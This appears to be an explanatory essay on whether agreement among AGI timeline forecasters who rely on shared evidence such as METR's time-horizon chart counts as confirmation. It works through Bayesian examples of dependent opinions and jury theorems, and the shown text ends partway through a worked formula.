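# Does agreement among AGI forecasters who share the same evidence count as confirmation?

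## What is in dispute when AGI forecasters agree?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most of what a skilled human can do. Researchers, forecasting groups and bloggers publish estimates of when it will arrive. Many of them rely on the same few models of how much computing power AGI would need and the same few charts of how fast AI systems are improving. Their estimates are often close together, and anyone who relies on them has to decide how much confidence that agreement should add.

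In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in Berkeley, both moved their forecasts earlier after reexamining the same chart. The chart, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks how long a task AI can complete. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that they had previously estimated that this length doubled about every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo's forecast for an "Automated Coder" (AI so good that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software engineering) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They had other reasons too, but they called METR's trend, despite its flaws, the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding.

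The agreement widened in November, when Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that all six of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of the six had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest single influence on them was again a METR document, this time *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rather than the chart. It put progress at the AI company at about twice its historical pace.

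The dispute is over how much more confident someone should be in the 2027 forecast after hearing five of these forecasters than after hearing one.

A timeline forecast spreads probability over a range of dates. The single year people quote is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For example, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance before 2029 has a median at the end of 2028. Two people can share a median and disagree about nearly everything else, if one puts all her probability in the years around it and the other puts a quarter of his after 2060. They can also give the same year for different events. The six authors gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, which is a much higher bar than replacing a company's researchers. So when forecasters all say 2027, it is worth checking how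 far they agree before asking what their agreement proves.

### The same flip or two flips

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example in which two people forecast whether a coin will land heads tomorrow. Nobody knows the coin's bias, meaning the long-run share of flips that land heads, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Both people therefore start at 1/2. Each then sees one flip and reports a probability of 2/3. According to Neyman, what a listener should believe after hearing both reports depends on whether the two people saw the same flip.

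The arithmetic is short. Call the bias p. Before any flip, the probability density over p is flat, equal to 1 everywhere. A coin with a high p is more likely to produce a head, so on seeing a head Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) multiplies the density by p and rescales it to sum to one. That gives 2p. The chance of heads tomorrow is the average of p under the new density:

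∫ p · 2p dp = 2/3, with p running from 0 to 1.

That is where both reports come from. If the two people saw the same flip, there has been one head and nothing more, and the right combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips, there have been two heads. The density becomes 3p², and the answer rises:

∫ p · 3p² dp = 3/4.

Averaging the two reports yields 2/3 in both cases, which is right for the shared flip and too timid for the separate ones.

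The two cases differ in conditional independence. Two opinions are independent given some fact if, once that fact is fixed, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Separate flips are independent given the bias, so for someone who knows that p is 0.7, a head on the first flip leaves the chance of a head on the second at 0.7. The flips are not independent for someone who does not know p, because a head on the first is evidence of a higher p and raises the chance of a head on the second from 1/2 to 2/3. When both people watch the same flip, their reports are dependent even given the bias, because one report still settles the other.

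It matters which fact is held fixed. Work on combining forecasts often fixes the true answer to the question, as *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) does in analyzing two experts whose signals are independent given the state of the world. Their opinions are then easy to combine. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and the combined odds are the starting odds times both factors. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) has an example that behaves this way. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, someone draws one at random, and two people forecast whether it is the two-headed one. A head is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so seeing one head moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. A head on a second, separate toss moves them to 4:1, a probability of 4/5.

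Apply that multiplication to Neyman's coin and it overshoots, giving 4/5 where the correct figure is 3/4. His flips are independent given the bias, but they are not independent given the thing the two people are forecasting, which is tomorrow's result. So even "they saw different evidence" does not fix the answer. The gap grows with the number of people, as the same calculations show when every forecaster reports 2/3:

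| Forecasters reporting 2/3 | All saw one flip | Separate flips, unknown bias | Separate flips, coin from the basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 6/7 (about 86%) | 32/33 (about 97%) |

A listener who hears only the reports cannot tell which column describes her situation. Satopää and colleagues point out that the two predictions in their own example don't show which case holds, so anyone combining them has to assume something about how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

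The coin example is too simple in one respect. A head has only one correct reading, and anyone who can do the sum gets 2/3, whereas a chart of AI progress has no single correct reading that forecasters can calculate. Satopää and colleagues, following earlier work by Hong and Page, describe two forecasters who follow the same campaign speech, one attending to what the candidate says and the other to how the audience reacts. They have the same information but may well reach different estimates. Forecasters who share a chart are in a somewhat similar position, because each had to work out separately how much the chart should affect their forecast.

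### The two best-known shared inputs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report nicknamed "Bio Anchors". It estimated how much computation would be needed to train a transformative AI system (one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) and how much a developer could afford in each future year. She based the first estimate on biology, spreading her probability over several reference points, or anchors. These ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, around 10^24 operations, to all the computation nervous systems performed in the course of evolution, around 10^41. For the second estimate, she projected the price of hardware, the efficiency of algorithms and the willingness of companies to spend. Her timeline forecast gave the probability, for each year, that the affordable amount would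 exceed the required amount, and its median fell around 2050.

Newer models have mostly replaced Bio Anchors. They still compare required with available computation, but they estimate the requirement from measurements of actual AI systems instead of the brain. One example is the AI Futures Model, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The original version used METR's measurements to set the "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better algorithms) that an Automated Coder would require. By August, Lifland and his coauthors were unhappy with this method, partly because nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

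METR's chart is the input that matters most today. It plots AI models by release date and 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, as models are usually much faster than people at tasks they can do.

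METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable human times it uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for predicting success or failure, to the agent's results. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, the curve can be written as

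probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β controls how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is exactly one half, and that is how METR reads off the horizon.

The individual horizon estimates are imprecise. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months after its publication, said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The slope of the trend is much more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons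 themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the difficulty of a doubling varies along the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Estimates in 2026 are closer to four months. METR also began to run out of tasks for the chart. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time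 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Nearly every AGI forecaster has probably seen this chart. The week it came out, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, called it "perhaps the most important single piece of evidence for short timelines". He extended the trend to predict that by late 2028 AI would handle multi-week tasks half the time. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times report from April 2026 reprinted in The Star, describes AI researchers, Wall Street investors and AI companies as obsessed with the chart, with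 the companies competing over their scores. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the chart is badly misleading about real work, and complains that other famous forecasts of fast progress often rest on the same concept and data. These sources don't show how heavily any one forecaster relies on the chart, but they make it unsafe to assume that two forecasts that agree are based on different evidence.

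### How opinions become linked

Shared evidence is only one reason two opinions may be related. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) imagine a patient who gets the same diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have looked at the same test results, talked to each other, or had similar training. Any of these could make the diagnoses match, and we can't tell which one did from the match alone, only from what happens when something goes wrong.

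An error in shared evidence affects every forecast that relies on it. For example, most of METR's longer tasks have only estimated human completion times, not measured ones. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025. If it did, everyone who shortened a forecast because of the speed-up made the same mistake, including people who have never met.

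Forecasters can also pass errors to one another when they communicate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published on 6 November, Cotra (2026) gave her own reading of METR's report on Anthropic and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for their comments. Their post with its 2027 forecasts followed four days later. Cotra now works at METR, although she had no part in the report, and the AI Futures Project has its office one floor above METR's. This is not evidence that anyone adopted anyone else's date, since people often comment on drafts without changing their minds. But a reader who treats the two posts as separate judgments is assuming, without having checked, that the forecasters did not influence each other.

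Similar training is the hardest link between forecasters to see, because they can share it without having read the same document or talked to each other. Todd closes his discussion of the chart with the advice "don't bet against straight lines on a graph". A forecaster who has learned that rule will extend METR's line, and will do the same with a line of AI revenue or computing costs. If the rule is a bad one for forecasting AGI, two people who learned it will make the same mistake even from entirely different data.

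### Count the evidence, or count the readings?

Some people think a listener should count the evidence once, however many forecasters cite it. METR did the measuring, and the fifth person to read its chart tested no new model and timed no new task. If the chart is a good guide, competent readers will all get roughly the right year from it, just as everyone who sees the same coin toss land heads arrives at 2/3. If it is a bad guide, perhaps because tasks that a computer can grade are easier for AI than ordinary work, all five will make the same mistake. Either way, a listener who grows more confident with each new name is double counting, because she treats opinions that rest on one piece of evidence as if each had its own. On this view, she would do better to find someone who has looked at different evidence.

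Others would have the listener count readings, where a reading is one forecaster's judgment of what the shared evidence supports and how much weight it deserves. METR's chart doesn't give a year for AGI, so a forecaster has to decide whether the trend will last, what horizon would amount to AGI, and how much tidy software tasks reveal about messier work. Competent people can disagree on all of this. METR itself wrote that much of the confidential evidence behind its Anthropic report had several plausible interpretations. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, responded to the same report and to the AI Futures Project's new forecasts, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%. When readings that could have differed agree on a year, one possible explanation is that the evidence does support that year. The agreement is then convergent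 judgment, and a listener who can't assess the chart herself has learned something from the fifth forecaster that she couldn't have learned from the first. The forecasters need not have seen different evidence for this argument to work, but each must have formed an independent impression, which is the forecast a person would give before taking anyone else's into account.

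## When does a second opinion add nothing?

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who cheats in a logic exam. She hasn't tried the problem herself, but she can see the answers of three friends who are about equally good at logic. Anna has written that a statement is false, while Beth and Chad have written that it is true. The two-to-one majority looks like a reason to side with Beth and Chad, but that reason seems to disappear when the student learns that Chad copied his answer from Beth.

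Chad clearly adds nothing here, but the reason is much harder to explain. The reason matters for AGI forecasts because forecasters who share a chart have something in common with Chad, even if none of them copied anyone. The student is like a listener who can't assess METR's chart herself and has only other people's opinions to go on.

### Goldman's argument against counting followers

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, including whether to side with the larger group. One of his examples was a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, sets out his argument, which applies Bayes' rule.

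Call the disputed claim H, and write X for the fact that the guru believes it. When a listener learns X, she multiplies her odds on H by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable X is if H is true than if H is false:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H).

Suppose that the guru is right five times out of six, whether H is true or false. The ratio is then 5/6 divided by 1/6, which is 5, and a listener who began with even odds ends up at 5:1, or 83%. Now she learns Y, the fact that a follower believes H too. The ratio for both facts together splits into two factors:

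P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The left-hand factor is the guru's 5, and the right-hand factor is the follower's. A blind follower believes H whenever the guru does, whether or not H is true, so both of his probabilities are 1. Their ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 5:1. Adding a thousand more blind followers would not change the odds.

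A less faithful follower can also add nothing. Suppose he agrees with the guru only 80% of the time because he misses some of the sermons. If he is equally likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, his factor is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman called such a follower a non-discriminating reflector. A second opinion helps only if the person giving it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the follower agreed with the guru 80% of the time when the guru was right and 40% of the time when he was wrong, his factor would be 2, and the listener would move to 10:1, or 91%.

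A second person's agreement can add support if they have evidence of their own. Goldman thought it could also add support if they start from the guru's opinion but think hard about possible objections before accepting it, and would have noticed at least some of the guru's mistakes. He concluded that a small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on one another.

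The philosophers Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly disagree about what people should do when equally good judges contradict them, but in 2010 both endorsed the principle that an extra opinion matters only so far as it is independent of opinions already taken into account. Elga, who thinks that the judges should move towards each other's views, called the principle "completely uncontroversial". Kelly, who thinks that people may sometimes stand firm, wrote that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He argued that the intellectual case for a religion would be no stronger if the birth rate among its adherents had been twice as high.

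### Followers who choose whom to follow

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) denies that the principle is true in general and says that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an "illegitimate assumption". According to Alves and Posselt, Coady objects that Goldman treats the listener's probabilities as fixed, even though learning about the follower may change them. For instance, a weather forecaster's followers may know nothing about the weather but still be good judges of weather forecasters.

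Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). If she initially gives rain a 50% chance, his forecast of rain raises her estimate to 70%. Then she hears that her neighbour believes him. The neighbour never looks at the sky, but trusts 80% of good forecasters and only 30% of useless ones. The neighbour's trust therefore raises the chance that this forecaster is good from 50% to 73%, and the chance of rain from 70% to 79%.

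Goldman's formula gives the same answer. A forecaster who is wrong about the rain is more likely to be a useless one, whom the neighbour probably wouldn't have trusted. So she agrees with him 62% of the time when he is right and 38% of the time when he is wrong, and her factor is about 1.6. She therefore isn't a non-discriminating reflector, at least for a listener who has doubts about the forecaster. Coady is right that a follower can add something, but his example is consistent with Goldman's test for when that happens. Coady, too, accepts that the principle has some truth to it, which he finds in economists' work on information cascades, where people copy those who chose before them.

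Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the principle even for people whose opinion rests completely on someone else's. She distinguishes people who rely on a source autonomously, who consider whether it is reliable, watch for reasons to doubt it, and compare what they hear with what they already believe, from people who rely on it non-autonomously and just repeat it.

If Chad copied Beth autonomously, he either checked her answer or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic, and Lackey thinks his agreement is worth something in both cases. If he copied her blindly, his agreement is worth nothing, but Lackey doesn't need a principle about dependence to explain that. Her argument concerns epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Someone who would have copied Beth no matter how bad she was at logic is not Beth's peer, and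 his opinion is worthless because it is irrational.

Lackey also thinks that opinions can count separately when they rest only partly on the same source. Alves and Posselt give the example of two experts who each read a new book in their field and accept a claim for which the book has the only evidence. A novice who hears from both experts has more reason to believe the claim than a novice who hears from one, because each expert judged the book using her own expertise. This is very close to the argument for counting each reading of METR's chart.

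Barnett accepts much of this but thinks Lackey's explanation of blind copying depends on what "peer" means. Peers could be people who are equally likely to form rational beliefs or people who are equally likely to form true ones, and two people can be peers in one sense but not the other. A mathematics student who regularly makes two errors that cancel out may score as well as one who makes none. If Chad copies Beth blindly, he is less rational than she is but exactly as accurate, since they always give the same answer. So anyone who defines peers by their accuracy, as Elga does, still needs a principle about dependence to explain why Chad's opinion adds nothing.

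### Agreement that anyone could have predicted

Barnett offers a better case for the principle, because it involves no copying and nobody in it is irrational. He imagines two methods for telling a chicken's sex by looking at it, both right 90% of the time. Dawn goes by how the bird moves its head, while millions of other people go by its strut. Nobody ever misapplies either method. A chicken walks past, and Dawn judges it female while the others all judge it male.

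An onlooker who knows all this should put the chance that the chicken is male at 50%, rather than being nearly certain. Because the methods are equally reliable, chickens that fool only the strut method must be about as common as those that fool only the head method, and she can't tell which kind she is looking at. Without Dawn, she should have put the chance at 90%, whether she had heard from all of the millions or just one.

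Even if those millions had never met and each had discovered the method alone, the onlooker would still gain nothing from hearing more than one of their opinions. This is a problem for the view that opinions are redundant only when people copy or talk to one another.

According to Barnett, in both blind copying and the strut method, an onlooker could have known beforehand that the opinions would match. He calls one person's belief completely dependent on another's if, in advance, it is rational to be certain that the first person would reach it given that the second did. The two beliefs together then support the claim exactly as strongly as the second person's belief alone. "In advance" means setting aside what the first person actually concluded, since otherwise every opinion would become predictable once heard. The definition also depends on what the listener knows, so the same opinion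 can be redundant for one listener and informative for another.

This helps with the cases that Lackey raised. Suppose Chad checks Beth's answer before he copies it. If the student knows that he never changes anything, she can be certain that he will agree, so his agreement still adds nothing. But suppose he has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake. If Beth is right 5/6 of the time and Chad never spoils a correct answer, then out of twelve problems they will, on average, agree on a right answer ten times, agree on a wrong one once, and disagree once. When they agree, they are right 10 times out of 11, so Chad's agreement raises the student's confidence from 83% to 91%.

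In the case of the vetted source, Chad doesn't check the answer. He considers whether Beth is generally good at logic, decides that she is, and copies her answer. If the student doesn't know how he assessed Beth, she can't be certain that he will agree, and when he does, she learns that he thinks well of Beth. If she already knows that he approved of Beth, she can predict his answer, so it adds nothing. His approval does give her an extra reason to trust Beth, but she would have that reason even if Chad had missed the exam.

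The weather forecaster example works the same way. Once the listener knows that her neighbour has decided to trust the forecaster, a forecast of rain brings her probability of rain to 79%. It stays at 79% whether or not the neighbour then hears the forecast and repeats it.

An opinion can also add nothing even if it can't be predicted from any single other opinion. Barnett describes a student who asks three friends for their answers and writes down the most popular one. She may well be the most reliable of the four, but someone who has already seen her friends' answers learns nothing from hers. Likewise, a forecaster who publishes the median of her colleagues' dates adds nothing for someone who has seen those dates. Or Chad might roll a die and copy Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He is right more often than he is wrong, and nobody can be sure what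 he will write. But anyone who knows Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. Goldman's ratio covers this case too, because Chad matches Beth 5/6 of the time whether she is right or wrong.

Barnett thinks that dependence is, strictly, a property of opinions rather than people, so it is a mistake to classify each forecaster as independent or not. Suppose that Beth writes her confidence next to each answer and that it never goes above 90%. When Chad sees 90%, he copies both the answer and the number. When he sees anything lower, he solves the problem himself and ends up 80% confident. Chad's opinion therefore adds nothing if they both report 90%, but it adds something if they both report 80%. Similarly, a forecaster might take her date for automated coding from the AI Futures Model and then estimate for herself how much longer it would take to automate everything else. A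 listener who has seen the model can ignore her date for coding but should still consider her estimate of the remaining time.

### How often are both of them wrong?

Most pairs of opinions lie somewhere between copying and complete independence. Barnett requires conditional independence, as in the coin example. Here the fact held fixed is whether the claim is true. The requirement can't be that one person's opinion tells us nothing about the other's, because two people who are each right 5/6 of the time must agree on at least 2/3 of all questions. Students can lack conditional independence without copying. If their teacher explains some topics well and others badly, they will tend to get the same questions wrong.

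When Beth and Chad are independent in this sense, the chance that both are right is 5/6 × 5/6, or 25/36, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/36. If they agree, one of these two things has happened, so the chance that they are right is 25/26, about 96%.

The same reasoning works for other pairs. Let w be the share of questions on which both are wrong. Each of them is wrong on 1/6 of the questions, so both are right on 2/3 + w of them, and

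P(right | they agree) = (2/3 + w) / (2/3 + 2w).

| Beth and Chad | Both wrong on | Confidence when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chad always copies Beth | 1/6 of questions | 83% |
| Chad sometimes copies Beth | 1/12, for example | 90% |
| Independent | 1/36 | 96% |
| Complementary skills | 1/72, for example | 98% |
| Never wrong together | none | 100% |

The figures of 83%, 96% and 100% come from Barnett. He gives only ranges for people who sometimes copy and for people with complementary skills, because the exact figure depends on how often they make the same mistake.

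Two people's agreement can be stronger evidence than if they were independent, provided they have different weaknesses and rarely err together. For example, an engineer and an economist might read the same chart of AI progress. The engineer might be good at noticing that the tasks are unrealistic, and the economist at noticing when a trend is about to run out of money. Both would have to miss a mistake for them to agree on it.

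The table holds each person's accuracy at 5/6. Even when other things are equal, Wright (2024) argues in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, greater independence does not guarantee that experts are the better guide when they agree. He is responding to a proof by another philosopher, Finnur Dellsén. In that proof, Dellsén compares two groups of experts and assumes that they are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. The more dependent group agrees more often overall, so under this assumption all its extra agreement is on false hypotheses. If the groups are instead equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, agreement in the more dependent group is the stronger evidence. Suppose each group agrees on a false hypothesis 10% of the time, but the more dependent group agrees on a true one 70% of the time and the other group 50%. Agreement then multiplies the odds that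 the hypothesis is true by 7 in the more dependent group and by 5 in the other.

Dependence could help people agree on truths if they pool what they know. Wright imagines two experts, Iris and Jill, neither of whom can rule out enough of the alternatives to a hypothesis on her own. After Jill explains her reasons, they can rule out the rest together. They agree because they talked, but Iris hasn't taken Jill's word for anything if she assessed the argument herself. A listener therefore has little reason to discount two AGI forecasters' agreement just because they discussed METR's chart before publishing. She needs to know how likely one forecaster was to accept a bad argument from the other, compared with a good one. If he would have accepted any argument the other gave, his agreement adds nothing.

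Wright also points out that experts can think for themselves and still add little to one another's opinions. Ten identical experts who decided separately would be like one person checking the same evidence ten times.

### Counting the answers that come from METR's chart

Suppose that the time horizon is now 16 hours and doubles every four months. How long will it take to reach a full month of a person's work, about 167 hours? The horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/16, roughly 10.4, and the time this takes is

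4 × log₂(167/16) ≈ 13.5 months.

This is only an illustration, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But everyone who starts from these numbers and calculates correctly gets 13.5 months, just as everyone who judges the chicken by its strut reaches the same verdict. If a hundred forecasters publish this answer, a listener who knows they all did the same calculation should count it once, even if the forecasters have never met. The second answer is a useful check on the first person's arithmetic, but the hundredth isn't. Pilditch and colleagues report that lay reasoners in earlier experiments failed to appreciate how redundant reports become when sources share their evidence, though they seemed to do better when the sources merely had similar backgrounds.

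But the answer depends on the doubling time, which forecasters have to choose. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, Lifland's estimate in April, the answer is about 15 months. With the 5.5 months that he and Kokotajlo had used before, it is almost 19. Forecasters who use the same doubling time have therefore agreed on an input that the arithmetic doesn't determine.

The most important choice is whether to trust the chart. Todd and Naam disagreed about this, so a listener can't predict whether someone will trust the chart just from knowing that he will study it, and agreement on that question can count as confirmation. Suppose she gives the chart a 50% chance of being a good guide to AGI, and thinks a competent reader would trust 80% of good charts and 30% of bad ones. If one reader trusts the chart, her estimate rises to 73%. If a second reader also trusts it, her estimate rises to 88%, provided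 the two judgments are independent given the chart's quality.

That condition may well fail. If the chart has a hard-to-see flaw that the first reader missed, the second probably missed it too. A forecaster who bets on every straight line would trust a bad chart as readily as a good one, so his trust has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives her no evidence about whether the chart is sound.

She should also not count a forecaster's trust in the chart and his date as two separate points in favor of 13.5 months. Once she knows that he trusts the chart, accepts the four-month doubling and takes a month of work as his target, she can work out his date herself. His date is like the answer Chad copied after approving of Beth.

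### When one source is better than several

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that a second report from the same source can sometimes support a hypothesis more strongly than a report from a different source, although the examples so far suggest otherwise. Pilditch and colleagues explain the result with measuring devices. Other things being equal, positive results from two different devices support a hypothesis more strongly than two positive results from the same device. But if nobody is sure that the device works, a second positive result from it is also evidence that it isn't just producing noise, which makes both results more credible. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable the device seemed to begin with.

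In a simple version, a device either always gives the right result or produces noise, which is positive one time in ten. Suppose each device has a 20% chance of working and the hypothesis starts at 50%. One positive result raises it to 78%. A second positive result raises it to 92% if it comes from a different device, but to 96% if it comes from the same one, because a device producing noise would rarely give two positives in a row. Repeating the same device loses its advantage if noise is positive half the time, when two devices give 69% and one device gives 67%. If noise is positive one time in ten, two different devices give stronger confirmation once each has more than about a 44% chance of working.

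Five forecasters who quote the same METR measurement have not repeated it, so this result is no reason to count them separately. It does apply to METR's own work. When METR tests a new model and the model's time horizon falls close to the line through the earlier ones, the new point supports the trend and is some evidence that the method measures something real. But repetition can only expose errors that vary from one measurement to the next. A systematic error in METR's estimates of human times would affect every new model's horizon, and the points might still lie on a smooth curve. Forecasters need a different kind of evidence to catch that error, such as data on AI companies' revenue.

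## How far can agreement on the same evidence raise confidence?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that the majority verdict of a large jury can be almost infallible even if each juror is only slightly better than a coin toss. His proof assumes that jurors err independently. People judging what METR's chart shows are a little like a jury, but they may well make the same mistakes for the same reasons. His result therefore needs a large correction before we can use it to judge how much their agreement should raise our confidence.

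### Condorcet's jury

The theorem is about questions with two possible answers, such as whether a defendant is guilty. It assumes that every juror has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the jurors are independent, which modern versions usually take to mean independent given the truth. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the jury (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches one.

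The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares jurors' votes to tosses of a single coin biased towards the truth. If each juror has a chance p of being right, then by the law of large numbers the share of correct votes in a big jury will be close to p. When p is more than half, the majority will therefore almost certainly be right. For example, if each juror is right 62% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a jury of three and about 99% of the time in a jury of 101.

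The jurors could instead be 101 people who have all studied METR's chart and are asked whether AGI will arrive before 2035. Even if each is right 62% of the time on questions like this, their answers aren't independent given the truth. If one reader is right, the chart is more likely to be a good guide, so the others are more likely to be right too, and the same reasoning applies to errors.

### One body of evidence, many readers

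*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) adapts the Condorcet jury theorem to shared evidence. In one example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, and every juror finds it incriminating. If each juror could bring separate evidence, a large enough jury would still reach the right verdict. But real jurors all review the same evidence, and the law forbids them to look for more.

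They illustrate the difference with two diagrams. In the diagram for Condorcet's model, an arrow runs from the truth to each juror's vote. In the diagram for their own model, one arrow runs from the truth to the body of evidence, and others run from the evidence to the votes. The jurors disagree because they interpret the same evidence differently. For example, one may take a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another as a sign of guilt. A juror may also miss the smile, so the model covers forecasters who have read only part of what METR published. It also covers jurors who talk to each other, if the "evidence" includes everything they said before they voted.

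For a forecast, the first arrow must be redrawn, because an event in the 2030s can't have influenced a chart from 2026. More plausibly, the underlying pace of AI progress influences both the chart and the date of AGI. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) discuss a murder trial with a similar structure, in which the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase affects both what the jurors believe and whether there was a murder, since it makes poisoning easier. Dietrich and List's result still holds with the arrow redrawn, because it requires only that the votes don't depend further on the truth once the evidence is taken into account.

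That requirement is the first of Dietrich and List's three assumptions, the common signal assumption that the truth makes no difference to how anyone votes once the evidence is fixed. The second, about competence, is that every juror has the same chance, above one half, of reaching the ideal reading of the evidence. The ideal reading is the conclusion the best possible interpreter would draw from that evidence without knowing the truth. The chance of reaching it can vary with the evidence, and Dietrich and List suggest it might be 95% when the evidence is overwhelming and 55% when it is sparse. The third assumption is that the jurors' votes are independent given the evidence.

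Evidence is misleading when even the best interpreter would draw the wrong conclusion from it, as in the hair example. In METR's case, misleading evidence is easy to confuse with misread evidence. If METR's estimates of human completion times contain an error that nobody could have detected, the evidence may be misleading. If METR disclosed a weakness and a forecaster overlooked it, the problem is the forecaster's reading, not the evidence. Adding more forecasters can help correct a misreading, but it can't correct for misleading evidence.

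The theorem has two halves:

1. As the number of jurors grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal reading approaches one.
2. As the number of jurors grows, the probability that the majority is *right* approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

The proof applies the law of large numbers again, to one body of evidence at a time. Once the evidence is fixed, each juror independently matches the ideal reading of that evidence with a probability above one half, so the majority of a large jury almost certainly matches it too. This is true for every possible body of evidence, so it is also true on average over all of them, which proves the first half. The second half follows because a majority that matches the ideal reading is right exactly when that reading is right, and how often that happens depends on the evidence, not on the number of jurors.

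Dietrich and List note that earlier models of dependent jurors mostly kept Condorcet's conclusion, provided the dependence was not too strong. For example, Philip Boland and his colleagues studied juries in which each member has some chance of copying an opinion leader. If that chance is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is a juror's chance of being right when judging independently, the jurors who think for themselves can outvote the leader when the leader is wrong, and a big enough jury is still almost always right. With p at 70%, each juror could copy the leader up to 28% of the time. Occasional copying therefore only slows the approach to certainty, whereas shared evidence keeps even a very large jury from reaching it.

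### An example: AGI before 2035

Suppose a listener starts with even odds on AGI before 2035. Suppose also that the forecasters' shared evidence points to the correct answer 80% of the time, whether or not AGI arrives by then, and that each forecaster independently has a 70% chance of interpreting that evidence correctly. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Write r for the 80% and p for the 70%. If AGI will arrive before 2035, there are two ways for n forecasters all to say that it will. The evidence may point the right way and all of them read it properly, which has probability r·pⁿ. Or the evidence may be misleading and all of them misread it, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − p)ⁿ. If AGI will not arrive before 2035, r and 1 − r change places. Bayes' rule then gives

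P(AGI before 2035 | all n say yes) = [r·pⁿ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ⁿ] / [pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ].

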